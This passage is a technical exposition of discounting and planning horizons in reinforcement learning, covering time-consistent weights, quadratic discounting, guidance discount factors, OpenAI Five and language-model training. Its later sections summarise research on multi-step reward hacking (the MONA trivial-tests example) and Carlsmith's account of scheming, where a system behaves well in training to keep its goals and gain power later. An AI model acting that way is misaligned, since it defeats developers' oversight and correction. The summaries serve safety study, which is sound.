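The same discount formula can lead to different choices depending on whether its weights are tied to fixed time steps or to delays from the present. Suppose an agent can have 10 at step 10 or 15 at step 11. If the reward at step k always has the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weight at step 11 is 5/6 of the weight at step 10, so the 15 is worth 1.25 times as much as the 10, both at step 1 and at step 10. If the weights apply to delays instead, so that the next reward always has the weight 1/2, the one after it 1/6 and so on, the comparison at step 1 is unchanged. But at step 10 the later reward has a third of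 the earlier one's weight, so the 15 is worth half as much as the 10 and the agent now prefers the 10.

The fixed lifetime also passes the test, because its last step falls on a fixed date. A window that always covers the next H steps fails because its end moves forward with each step. This is why the agent that looked only two cycles ahead in the waiting problem never acted. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with such windows rarely behave this badly, presumably because most games do not reward endless delay.

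Raising γ as the agent gets older also fails. An agent that uses γ = 0.95 now and γ = 0.99 later would plan today never to make the 20-step investment, but would make it once its γ had risen, because the ratio between the weights it gives to two given dates would have changed.

Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that when an agent changes its plans, the value it loses, judged by its original weights, is bounded by the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cannot cause a large loss, and neither can stopping the calculation at a great enough depth.

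An agent with seriously inconsistent weights can protect itself by predicting its own later choices. In one example, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at the next three steps, but at the second step it will give weights of 3 and 1 to the last two. It can take a reward of 4 now, which is worth 8. Or it can take 1 now and choose at the second step between an immediate reward of 3 and a patient option that pays 1 then and 3 at the third step. With the patient option, the plan is worth 9 today. But at the second step the agent will value the immediate 3 at 9 and the patient option at only 6, so it will take the 3, which makes the plan worth only 5 today. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 now.

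This method treats the agent's later selves as players in a game, and it can give more than one answer. In a version of the waiting problem where acting at step k pays k/(k + 1), there are two solutions for an agent with a two-step window. In one, the agent is ready to act at every odd step and collects 1/2. In the other, it is ready at every even step and collects 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

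### Horizons that grow with age

An agent can become more farsighted over time without abandoning its plans if the weights on its rewards are fixed to dates. Hutter recommends quadratic discounting, which gives the reward at step k a weight of about 1/k². The version 1/(k(k + 1)) is easier to work with because the weights from step k onwards add up to exactly 1/k. After another h steps, a fraction k/(k + h) of that total remains, which is one half when h = k. The agent's effective horizon therefore equals its age.

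Hutter's calculations also cover weights that fall more slowly.

| Weight of the reward at step k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^k | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 | 10,000 |
| k^(−1.5) | about 3k | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | 10,000 | 100 million |

A quadratic discount gives the agent a horizon that grows with its age, so nobody has to choose a timescale for it. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a different one for every discount factor γ, so they considered the quadratic discount more promising than the geometric one. Their final measure has no explicit discount and instead limits the total reward that an environment can give. Hutter also finds a growing horizon natural, since people of age k years do not usually seem to plan more than about the next k years.

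In the investment problem, an agent with quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)) would accept a one-time offer from step 20 onwards, when its horizon reaches the 20 steps that the investment takes. If the offer stays open, the agent waits longer. Postponing the investment by one step from step j gains 1 at step j and loses 2 at step j + 20. The gain has the greater weighted value up to step 47, so the agent invests at step 48. An agent with the more slowly decaying weights k^(−1.5) invests at step 35. The quadratic agent's starting step is about 2.4 times the length of the investment, so it does eventually undertake a 2,000-step project, but not until about step 4,800.

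Quadratic discounting has the drawback of making the agent very impatient at the beginning, when half of its total weight falls on the first reward. At that point it passes up the same 20-step investment that an agent with γ = 0.99 would make immediately. The quadratic agent's choices also depend on its clock, unlike a geometric agent's, so restarting it with the clock reset to step 1 makes it impatient again.

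A growing horizon solves the bandit problem. At step k, the next pull accounts for only 1/(k + 1) of the quadratic agent's remaining weight. As the agent gets older, the reward it risks by testing the neglected arm again therefore shrinks relative to the reward that could follow. It eventually goes back to an arm it had abandoned after a few failures. Hutter reports that agents with quadratic discounting learn to do as well as possible in bandits and, more generally, in a class of environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake.

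*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an extreme case, the universal discount 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. The weights have a finite sum, but the horizon eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate, because a program for k needs only a fixed number of extra bits to print k², 2^k or any other computable function of k. A reward at step 2^k, for example, therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of a reward at step k.

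Under this discount, the agent would care far more about the reward at the step numbered 1 followed by a thousand zeros than about the rewards at most much earlier steps whose numbers have no short description. A very short program can print that number, while most numbers of the same length need a program of more than 3,000 bits. No real agent could use the exact weights, because no program can calculate K(k) for every k. The value of K(k) also depends on the programming language, so this discount replaces the choice of a timescale with the choice of a language.

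### When average and discounted value agree

Hutter's main theorem is that if average reward and discounted value both approach limits, the two limits are equal. The average is over the first m steps, as m grows, and the discounted value is from step k onwards, as k grows. Hutter divides the discounted value by the total remaining weight, so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. The theorem holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

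Either limit may fail to exist. The alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ... have an average of 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 their discounted value keeps switching between 0.526 before a one and 0.474 before a zero. If the runs of ones and zeros grow steadily longer, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the average is still 1/2, but the geometric value eventually swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because rewards beyond the current run count for little when a long run begins. The quadratic value of the same sequence converges to 1/2, because the agent's horizon grows to cover more and more runs.

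Hutter shows that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Power discounts such as the quadratic one satisfy both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

The choice of discount still matters, because the theorem compares two ways of valuing one sequence of rewards, while an agent chooses between sequences. Carrying on forever has an average of 1 and a discounted value of 1, while the investor's later income has an average of 2 and, once the investment is complete, a discounted value of 2. Both cases agree with the theorem, but the agent with γ = 0.95 still carries on, because it decides before the higher income begins.

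### Experiments with simulated agents

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compared three kinds of discounting in a small simulation. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the path. The agent knew the environment exactly, so it had nothing to learn. It planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures. In most runs it looked 10 steps ahead and used 10,000 samples. To check whether the agent kept to its plans, the researchers compared each action with the one it had planned a step earlier.

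| Discounting | Setting | Reported behavior | Total reward in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ of 0.4 or less | Always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | Switches erratically | not given |
| Geometric | γ of 0.6 or more | Always follows the path | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Always plans to start the path at the next step | 792 |
| Power | k^(−1.01) | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then changes over gradually | 15,412 |

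The geometric and power agents never departed from their plans. The hyperbolic agent, which weighted a reward delayed by t steps by 1/(1 + κt), departed from its plan at only one tested setting, κ = 1.8. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then follow the path, so it took the 4 all 200 times. After the first 100 steps, the power agent collected the large prize at shorter and shorter intervals, until it followed the path all the time.

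These patterns match the theory, but they appeared at different settings than the published formulas predict. With a prize of 1,000 at every sixth step, exact planning favors the path for any γ above about 0.36, and at γ = 0.5 the path is worth almost four times as much as the repeated rewards of 4. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent wavered at 0.5 because the two options were close in value and the search was inaccurate, but by this calculation the values were not close.

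The hyperbolic results are harder to explain. Agents with κ above 1.8 followed the path and those with κ below 1.8 did not, although a larger κ makes the weights fall faster and should make an agent less patient. Under the printed formula, every κ tested, from 1 to 3, favors the path. The power discount also favors the path, even at the first step, where the prize is worth about 164 and six rewards of 4 are worth about 10 in total. The simulation usefully demonstrates procrastination and growing patience, but its values of γ, κ and the exponent are not a reliable guide for designers.

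### What growing horizons do to learning

A growing horizon has a further disadvantage for an agent that has to discover how its environment works. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) considered every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. They called an agent weakly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the average gap between the value it achieves and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. Such an agent can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. No such agent exists for the weights 1/(k(k + 1)). One does exist under geometric discounting, although no computer program can implement it.

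The proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which pays 1/2, and "down", which pays slightly less. The agent cannot rule out that a long enough run of "down" would unlock something better. For an agent whose horizon equals its age, a reward that takes about t further steps to unlock still matters at step t, so to test for one properly, the agent must choose "down" from step t until about step 2t. If "down" pays ε less than "up", a test of this length puts the average value over the first 2t steps at least ε/16 below the best possible, however large t is. If the agent keeps running such tests, its average gap never goes to zero, but if it stops, it will miss the better reward in some environment where it exists.

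A geometric agent avoids this dilemma because its horizon stays the same. It can test less often as it ages, so that the share of its life taken up by tests approaches zero. This is compatible with Hutter's finding about bandits, where a single pull already gives some information and the agent does not have to spend much of its life finding out whether an arm is good.

Recent work on learning still relies on bounded horizons. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe a theoretical agent that predicts its future returns without building a model of its environment. They prove that if the predictors it considers include a correct one, its value eventually comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible. The main proof assumes a fixed γ between 0 and 1. An appendix extends it to consistent discounts that fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence, which keeps the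 horizon bounded. The proof does not cover the quadratic discount, because the ratio between its successive weights, k/(k + 2), approaches 1.

The agent needs a bounded horizon because it learns by comparing its predictions with the returns that follow, and a return over H steps is known only after H steps. For a margin of 0.1, the proof requires returns over at least 149 steps at γ = 0.95 and at least 917 at γ = 0.99. If the horizon kept growing, no fixed H would be enough, and the agent would have to wait longer and longer to check each prediction.

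The guarantee also depends on measuring value with the agent's own γ. Kim and Lee require rewards between 0 and 1, so we halve the payments in the investment problem to 1/2 and 1 per step. At γ = 0.95, refusing the 20-step investment is then worth 0.5 on their scale, and accepting it 0.36. An agent that learns to come within 0.1 of the best value will learn to refuse.

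## Choosing a discount factor in training

The discount factor γ used to train an agent can differ from the one used to evaluate it. Engineers who care about rewards far in the future often train with a smaller γ, partly because planning over a shorter horizon takes less computation. Another reason is that an agent with limited experience can learn a better policy if it plans less far ahead, even when that policy is evaluated with the larger γ.

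### Evaluation and guidance

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the problem and is used to measure how good a policy is. The guidance discount factor, γ, is used by the planning algorithm, and the engineer can choose it. If the agent has an exact model of its environment and unlimited computation, there is no reason for the two to differ.

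A model estimated from a few observations contains errors, and a high γ magnifies them. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.6 now, action B gives 0.5, and both lead to the same future. From its limited data, the agent wrongly estimates that later rewards will be 0.05 per step higher after B. At γ = 0.99, this error adds 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 to B's estimated value, so the agent picks B and gets 0.1 less reward. At γ = 0.5, it adds only 0.05, and the agent correctly picks A. The error changes the decision at any γ above two-thirds. If the difference in later rewards were real, the agent with γ = 0.5 would still pick A and miss the higher rewards.

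Jiang and colleagues explain the effect by fixing the states, actions and rewards, then counting the policies that could be best for at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. For example, a policy that is best at γ = 0.9 in one environment is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slowed-down version, where the agent stays in its current state about 91% of the time. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates and the same limited data, the agent is more likely to overfit, choosing a policy that merely suits the errors in its model.

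### The error bound

The planning loss is the value that an agent gives up by using its own policy instead of the best one. Jiang and colleagues measure both policies in the true environment with γ_eval and take the largest gap at any state. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √((1/2n) · log(2|S||A||Π| / δ))

Here R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent knows them exactly, so it only has to estimate the transitions. A companion theorem doesn't require the agent to know the rewards and uses a different measure of complexity.

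The first term is the loss from planning with a γ other than γ_eval, and it vanishes when the two are equal. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, so some intermediate γ usually gives the smallest total.

In an example with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ_eval = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and |Π| at its maximum of 1,024, the first term is 100 − 1/(1 − γ). With about 10,900 samples of every action in every state, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.9, where the first term is 90 and the second is 5. At γ = 0.99, the first term is zero but the second is 500. Doubling the quasi-horizon that minimizes the bound, from 10 steps to 20, requires four times as much data.

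The bound of 95 guarantees very little, because no policy in this example can lose more than 100. The formula shows whether the best γ rises or falls as data accumulate, but an engineer could not use it to pick a value.

### Tests of the trade-off

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to 5 of the states. For each environment, they drew 1,000 data sets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs, with 10 random actions per run. They estimated a model from each data set, computed the best policy in that model for values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated all the policies in the true environment at γ_eval = 0.99.

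The loss was typically U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate γ. The average best γ rose with the amount of data, and the best γ tended to rise in almost every individual environment too. But even with 50 runs the average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to a quasi-horizon of less than three steps, when the problem required 100.

This result depends on the environment. When random transitions quickly scatter the agent across the states, its actions have few lasting consequences, so planning with a short horizon loses little. But in the 20-step investment problem, where the agent gives up 1 per step to earn 2 per step later, an agent planning with γ = 0.65 would refuse the investment however much data it had.

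Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with too many states for exact planning, where they planned with a tree search that sampled possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures, the search did best at an intermediate depth, which grew with the number of samples. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the experiment with random environments and found the same result. In the experiments in *POMRL* (2022), accurate prior knowledge of the transitions also lengthened the best horizon, just as extra data does.

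The trade-off persists in newer systems that learn a model of their environment with neural networks. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that normally looks 6 steps ahead and replans after every step. In tests that kept the trained model fixed and varied only the planning horizon, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at 6 steps, because prediction errors compounded along the plan.

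An engineer who cannot compute the best γ can estimate it from the data by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues divided their recorded transitions into three parts, computed a policy from two of them for each candidate γ, and scored the policy at γ_eval in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score. Over 10,000 random environments, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. They warn that it can be biased when the held-out part is small, because the score may overstate how good a short-sighted policy is.

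A low γ can also stop an agent from collecting the information it needs. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that gives extra value to information with one that plans only for reward. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically, making about two observations in a bandit task and about six in a diagnosis task before acting. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate was 22 percentage points higher in the bandit task and 7 points higher in the diagnosis task. In a simpler task both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

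### A lower γ as a penalty on large estimates

Many agents never build a model. They learn values directly by temporal-difference learning, in which the agent nudges its estimate V(s) after each step towards the reward it received plus γV(s′). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed exactly what a lower γ does here. Training with γ produces the same sequence of estimates as training with the larger γ_eval and adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the error that the algorithm minimizes, where

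λ = (γ_eval − γ) / 2γ

To make the match exact, the rewards must also be multiplied by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval.

For example, suppose the current estimates are V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 6, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, so V(s) rises by 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. With γ_eval = 0.99, the reward becomes 1.1 and the target 7.04, which is 2.04 above the current estimate. The penalty, with λ = 0.05, subtracts 0.5 from this difference, leaving 1.54. Multiplying by the reduced learning rate of 0.0909 gives the same increase of 0.14.

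Penalties of this kind, called regularizers, are a standard way to reduce overfitting because they discourage extreme estimates based on little data. But the equivalence means the penalized learner is just as short-sighted as one trained with the lower discount factor. An agent that earns 1 per step forever should value its position at 100 when γ is 0.99. With the penalty and the rescaled reward, its estimate settles at 10, the value at γ = 0.9, however much data it collects.

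Amit and colleagues tested when the trade is worthwhile. In 1,000 random environments on a 4 × 4 grid, with γ_eval = 0.99, a smaller γ clearly improved the estimates when data were scarce. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well. Lowering γ helped more when the data covered the states evenly, which fits the formula, because it penalizes rarely visited states less and unvisited ones not at all. Lowering γ also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment, which made a short record less representative.

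They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and judged them by total undiscounted reward. At 200,000 steps, values of γ near 0.99 did best. With less training, lower values generally did better, for example 0.8 on one task. Results varied widely between tasks, and Amit and colleagues recommend trying several values for each combination of task and data size.

### An objection for tasks without an end

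In this work, γ is a setting that helps an agent do well by some other measure. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that the discounted problem doesn't define such a measure for continuing tasks, which have no natural end (controlling the temperature of a data center, for example). Their argument assumes function approximation, meaning that the agent represents its policy with a limited set of parameters, as a neural network does, because a table with an entry for every state would be too large.

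Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Some policy always meets this condition when the agent uses a full table, but there may be none when it uses function approximation. Suppose the network cannot distinguish states X and Y and must take the same action in both. One policy is worth 10 from X and 4 from Y, and the other is worth 6 from X and 9 from Y. Neither is better in both states, so the definition doesn't rank them.

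We could rank policies by a weighted sum of their state values, but Naik and colleagues find the natural choices of weights unsatisfactory. Weighting only the starting state favors the early part of a life that never ends, and the agent may never return to that state. If we instead weight each state by how often the policy visits it, γ doesn't affect the ranking, because the weighted discounted value equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ.

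If an agent's rewards alternate between 1 and 0 forever, the discounted value at γ = 0.5 is 1.33 before a 1 and 0.67 before a 0. The mean of these two values is 1, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives 0.5, which is the average reward per step. The same calculation with any other γ below 1 also gives 0.5.

The choice of γ matters in practice because common algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, and that action can depend on γ. Naik and colleagues give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after five steps. If the 2 arrives on the fifth step and both routes then return to the start, the algorithm chooses the larger reward only when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, so γ must be above 0.841. The action with the larger reward has the higher average reward whatever γ is. A high enough γ makes the algorithm choose correctly,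 but most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ rises.

Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing average reward, but this gives an agent no reason to hurry. Their objection is weaker when training consists of separate episodes with a natural starting point, because every policy can then be ranked by its expected total from the start. They add that engineers should treat some tasks as continuing because their episodes are so long.

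### The horizon of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the opposing base. A game lasts about 45 minutes on average, which gave the system episodes of about 20,000 steps.

During one Dota 2 training run, OpenAI (2018) gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. OpenAI noted that the longest half-lives in two well-known reinforcement learning papers were 0.5 and 4.4 seconds. Even at the higher setting, the game lasted almost nine half-lives.

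*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports quasi-horizons, which are about 1.4 times the corresponding half-lives. The quasi-horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. The table compares several of the settings.

| Setting | Quasi-horizon | Half-life | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 2.5 × 10^−18 |
| Starting point of the horizon test | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 3 × 10^−7 |
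| Longest horizon of the second agent | 6 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 0.0006 |
| γ = 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
| Final setting of OpenAI Five | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 0.04 |
| Run rewarded only for winning | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | 0.47 |

To test the effect of the horizon, the developers took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training with several different horizons, and measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest ones tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. The developers started with a skilled agent because they expected long-range planning to appear only in skilled play, so the test doesn't establish that a beginner would benefit from the same horizon. Starting with a low γ and raising it later also fits the finding that the best γ increases with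 experience.

The final increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, seems to have mattered little. The developers later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The comparison isn't clean, because the original agent had trained through months of changes to the game and to its own network. But the developers also list the final increase among the changes that proved unimportant.

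### Paying at once for distant progress

An agent can play well toward a distant win even when discounting makes that win worth almost nothing at the start, because most of its rewards arrive much earlier. In OpenAI Five, the agent earned 5 points for winning, 2.25 for destroying one of the enemy's outer towers, and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and it lost 1 point when its hero died. At the start of a 45-minute game with γ = 0.9997, the 5 points for winning are worth about 0.012, as much as two units of gold collected immediately. (This ignores adjustments that shared rewards among teammates and subtracted the opponents' rewards.) The earlier rewards strongly encouraged the agent to collect gold and destroy towers, and players who do that tend to win.

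This makes some of the evidence for patience ambiguous. OpenAI saw the system give up gold to attack towers as a group, and took this as a sign that it was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". But destroying towers brought a large reward within minutes, so a half-life of five minutes is enough to explain the choice, even if the agent gave almost no weight to the final win.

The reward scheme contained another exponential factor. Heroes grow stronger and collect larger rewards as a game goes on, so most of the learning would have focused on the late game. To offset this, the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. By minute 45 the factor is about 0.1, so a win counts about ten times as much relative to gold as it did at the start.

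To see how much the extra rewards mattered, the developers trained a version that was rewarded only for winning, with a horizon of one hour. It learned far more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It seemed weaker in the opening and better at coordinating fights near the end. In an earlier one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI found that training on wins alone was about ten times slower and reached a lower level of play. A long horizon can replace intermediate rewards to some extent, but the agent then needs much more experience to learn.

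The same device works in the investment problem. An agent with γ = 0.95 won't spend 20 steps building, because investing is worth 14.3 to it and carrying on is worth 20. An extra reward of 0.45 for each step of building adds about 5.8, which raises the value of investing to 20.1, so the agent invests. A greedy agent, with γ = 0, would need an extra reward of more than 1 per step. This method relies on the designer, rather than the agent, to judge that building is worthwhile in the long run.

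Such rewards change what the agent is trying to do, unlike potential-based shaping, a common technique that only speeds up learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a progress score Φ and rewards the agent with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. When we discount these rewards and add them up, every score after the first cancels. If the scores are bounded, the total is −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. An agent with γ = 0.95 would still refuse the investment, though it might learn to refuse it sooner. The developers of OpenAI Five modeled their rewards loosely on this technique but acknowledged that its guarantees did not apply.

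Rewarding progress in a way that changes the agent's choices creates its own risk. If the designer rewards something that only resembles progress, the agent will pursue that instead.

### A myopic agent with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only its next reward. This safety measure is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes an early action that sets up an undeserved reward later. The agent's training reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be in the future.

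The researchers built three kinds of environment: test-driven software development, loan applications, and small grid worlds. They conclude that the method can mitigate multi-step reward hacking.

A two-step programming task shows how the discount factor can change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 if the program passes. An overseer also rewards the tests, giving 0.8 for careful ones and 0.4 for trivial ones. The program passes careful tests half the time and trivial tests always. If training credits the choice of tests with both rewards and doesn't discount (γ = 1), careful tests earn an average of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and trivial tests earn 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. With γ = 0 between the two steps, only the overseer's reward counts toward that choice, so the agent learns to write careful tests.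 Any γ below 0.8 gives the same result in this example.

The protection from training with γ = 0 depends on the overseer. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up a later reward that the overseer did not anticipate, but for the same reason it won't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. Setting γ to zero also won't help if the overseer approves of trivial tests, and it doesn't determine what the finished system will care about.

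### Discounting in the training of language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is a step and the model earns a reward only when the answer is complete, even a mild discount has a large effect. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004% of its value. At γ = 0.999, a 500-token answer that is correct 60% of the time is worth about 0.36 of the full reward at the start, while a 2,000-token answer that is correct 90% of the time is worth about 0.12. Training would push the model towards the shorter, less reliable answer unless γ were above about 0.9997.

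Because answers end, the designer can set γ = 1. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used method, does so in effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model in 2025. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. In the standard version, every token in an answer gets the same credit regardless of its position, based on how the answer's score compares with the others. Developers of the largest commercial models publish few details of their training, so they may not all use γ = 1.

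With γ = 1, the end of the episode sets the horizon, as retirement does for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The horizon is at most the maximum answer length when an episode is a single answer, and in a long task with many tool calls it extends until the task ends and the grader scores it. A consequence that appears a month later affects training only if the grader predicts it, so here too whoever designs the reward has to supply the long-term judgment.

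## Checking whether a trained system values the future as its training did

A designer can know a system's training discount factor and the length of its training episodes without knowing how the finished system weighs the future. The discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts when the training algorithm updates the system, and the episode length determines which consequences can affect an update. The system's own preferences between sooner and later outcomes show in its choices, including choices it never faced in training.

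Suppose a designer trains a system on ten-minute tasks with one step per second. At γ = 1, a reward in the ninth minute counts as much as one in the first, and nothing in the eleventh minute counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward's weight halves every 69 seconds of delay, so most of the weight falls well within the episode. In either case, we don't know whether the finished system would give up a good result today for a better one next year, because it never faced that choice in training.

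### Goals that reach beyond the episode

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power afterwards. Such a system would need goals that extend beyond its training episodes. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which an action's consequences can directly affect the training updates. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period is at most six months and may be much shorter.

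The incentivized episode can differ from what a designer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. For example, training a language model to predict the next token also favors internal computation that helps it predict later tokens. A designer who treated each token as an episode would underestimate the length of the incentivized episode.

One reason to expect a system to acquire its training horizon is that acting on longer-term goals lowers its reward. Carlsmith imagines a model with five minutes to solve a math problem. It uses the time to write a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because that makes an eventual solution more likely. The model scores badly, and the training update makes such behavior less likely.

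Designers can also create these conflicts on purpose. Suppose a system can collect 10 gold coins during an episode, or collect 6 and leave 4 to grow into 40 after the episode ends. Leaving the 4 earns it less reward, so training pushes it towards taking all 10.

Training can't distinguish between a short-term goal and a long-term one unless the two sometimes conflict. A system that learned to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes might want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If it never has a chance during training to trade coins now for coins later, both goals lead to the same behavior and the same reward. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. A system trained in five-minute episodes to solve a problem could still want it solved after the five minutes are up. He also points out that evolution has been running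 for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion years.

Even a goal with a time limit may extend further into the future than the designer expects, because the system may measure time in different units from the designer. A software assistant might learn to finish each task within 100 clicks. In training, 100 clicks might take a minute, but in use they could be spread over a month.

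A designer may also want a system to have long-term goals, and may reward it for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profits years later. As with the overseer's approval in MONA, the reward arrives early but depends on a judgment about the future. The system might learn to care about the approval, or about long-term profit itself.

Carlsmith also considers whether training might extend the time horizon of a system's goals, because a system with long-term goals would seek high reward as a means to later power. He is unsure that it could, since each update changes the system only slightly and a slightly longer horizon may bring no extra reward. He compares it to making tiny changes to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in order to turn him into someone who plans for the distant future. He doesn't rule it out, because small changes in a system with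 very many parameters can have surprising results.

The gold-coin test is most informative before a system understands that it is in training. After that, a system that wants coins over all time might take the 10 coins now to prevent the designer from changing its goal. Passing the test would then be weak evidence that the system wants coins only within the episode.

These arguments suggest checking how often a system's training tasks allowed it to give up reward within the episode for something later, though they don't give us a probability. If the tasks never allowed this, we can learn very little from the training record about whether the system would make that sacrifice.

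### Agents with γ = 0 that invested in later reward

Setting γ to zero may not be enough to make an agent behave myopically. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous actions.

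| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next by 1, so it is worthwhile for any γ above 0.5. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, but an agent with γ = 0 should still defect. The researchers wanted this behavior because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to manipulate its circumstances for later gain.

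With a standard learning algorithm and γ = 0, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, the loop replaced the worst-performing 20% of agents with copies of agents from the best 20% and adjusted settings such as the learning rate. It ranked agents by their reward at the last step of the interval. By then, an agent that had cooperated throughout was earning 0 and one that had defected throughout was earning −0.5. The loop therefore favored cooperators, although each agent's own learning ignored future rewards.

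Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent for the loop to copy. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which give the loop more chances to copy agents.

Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop's longer time horizon can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating agents, each earning a reward of 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. One step later, both earn −0.5, and the loop begins to replace them with cooperators. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step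 ago, so cooperation correlates with high reward.

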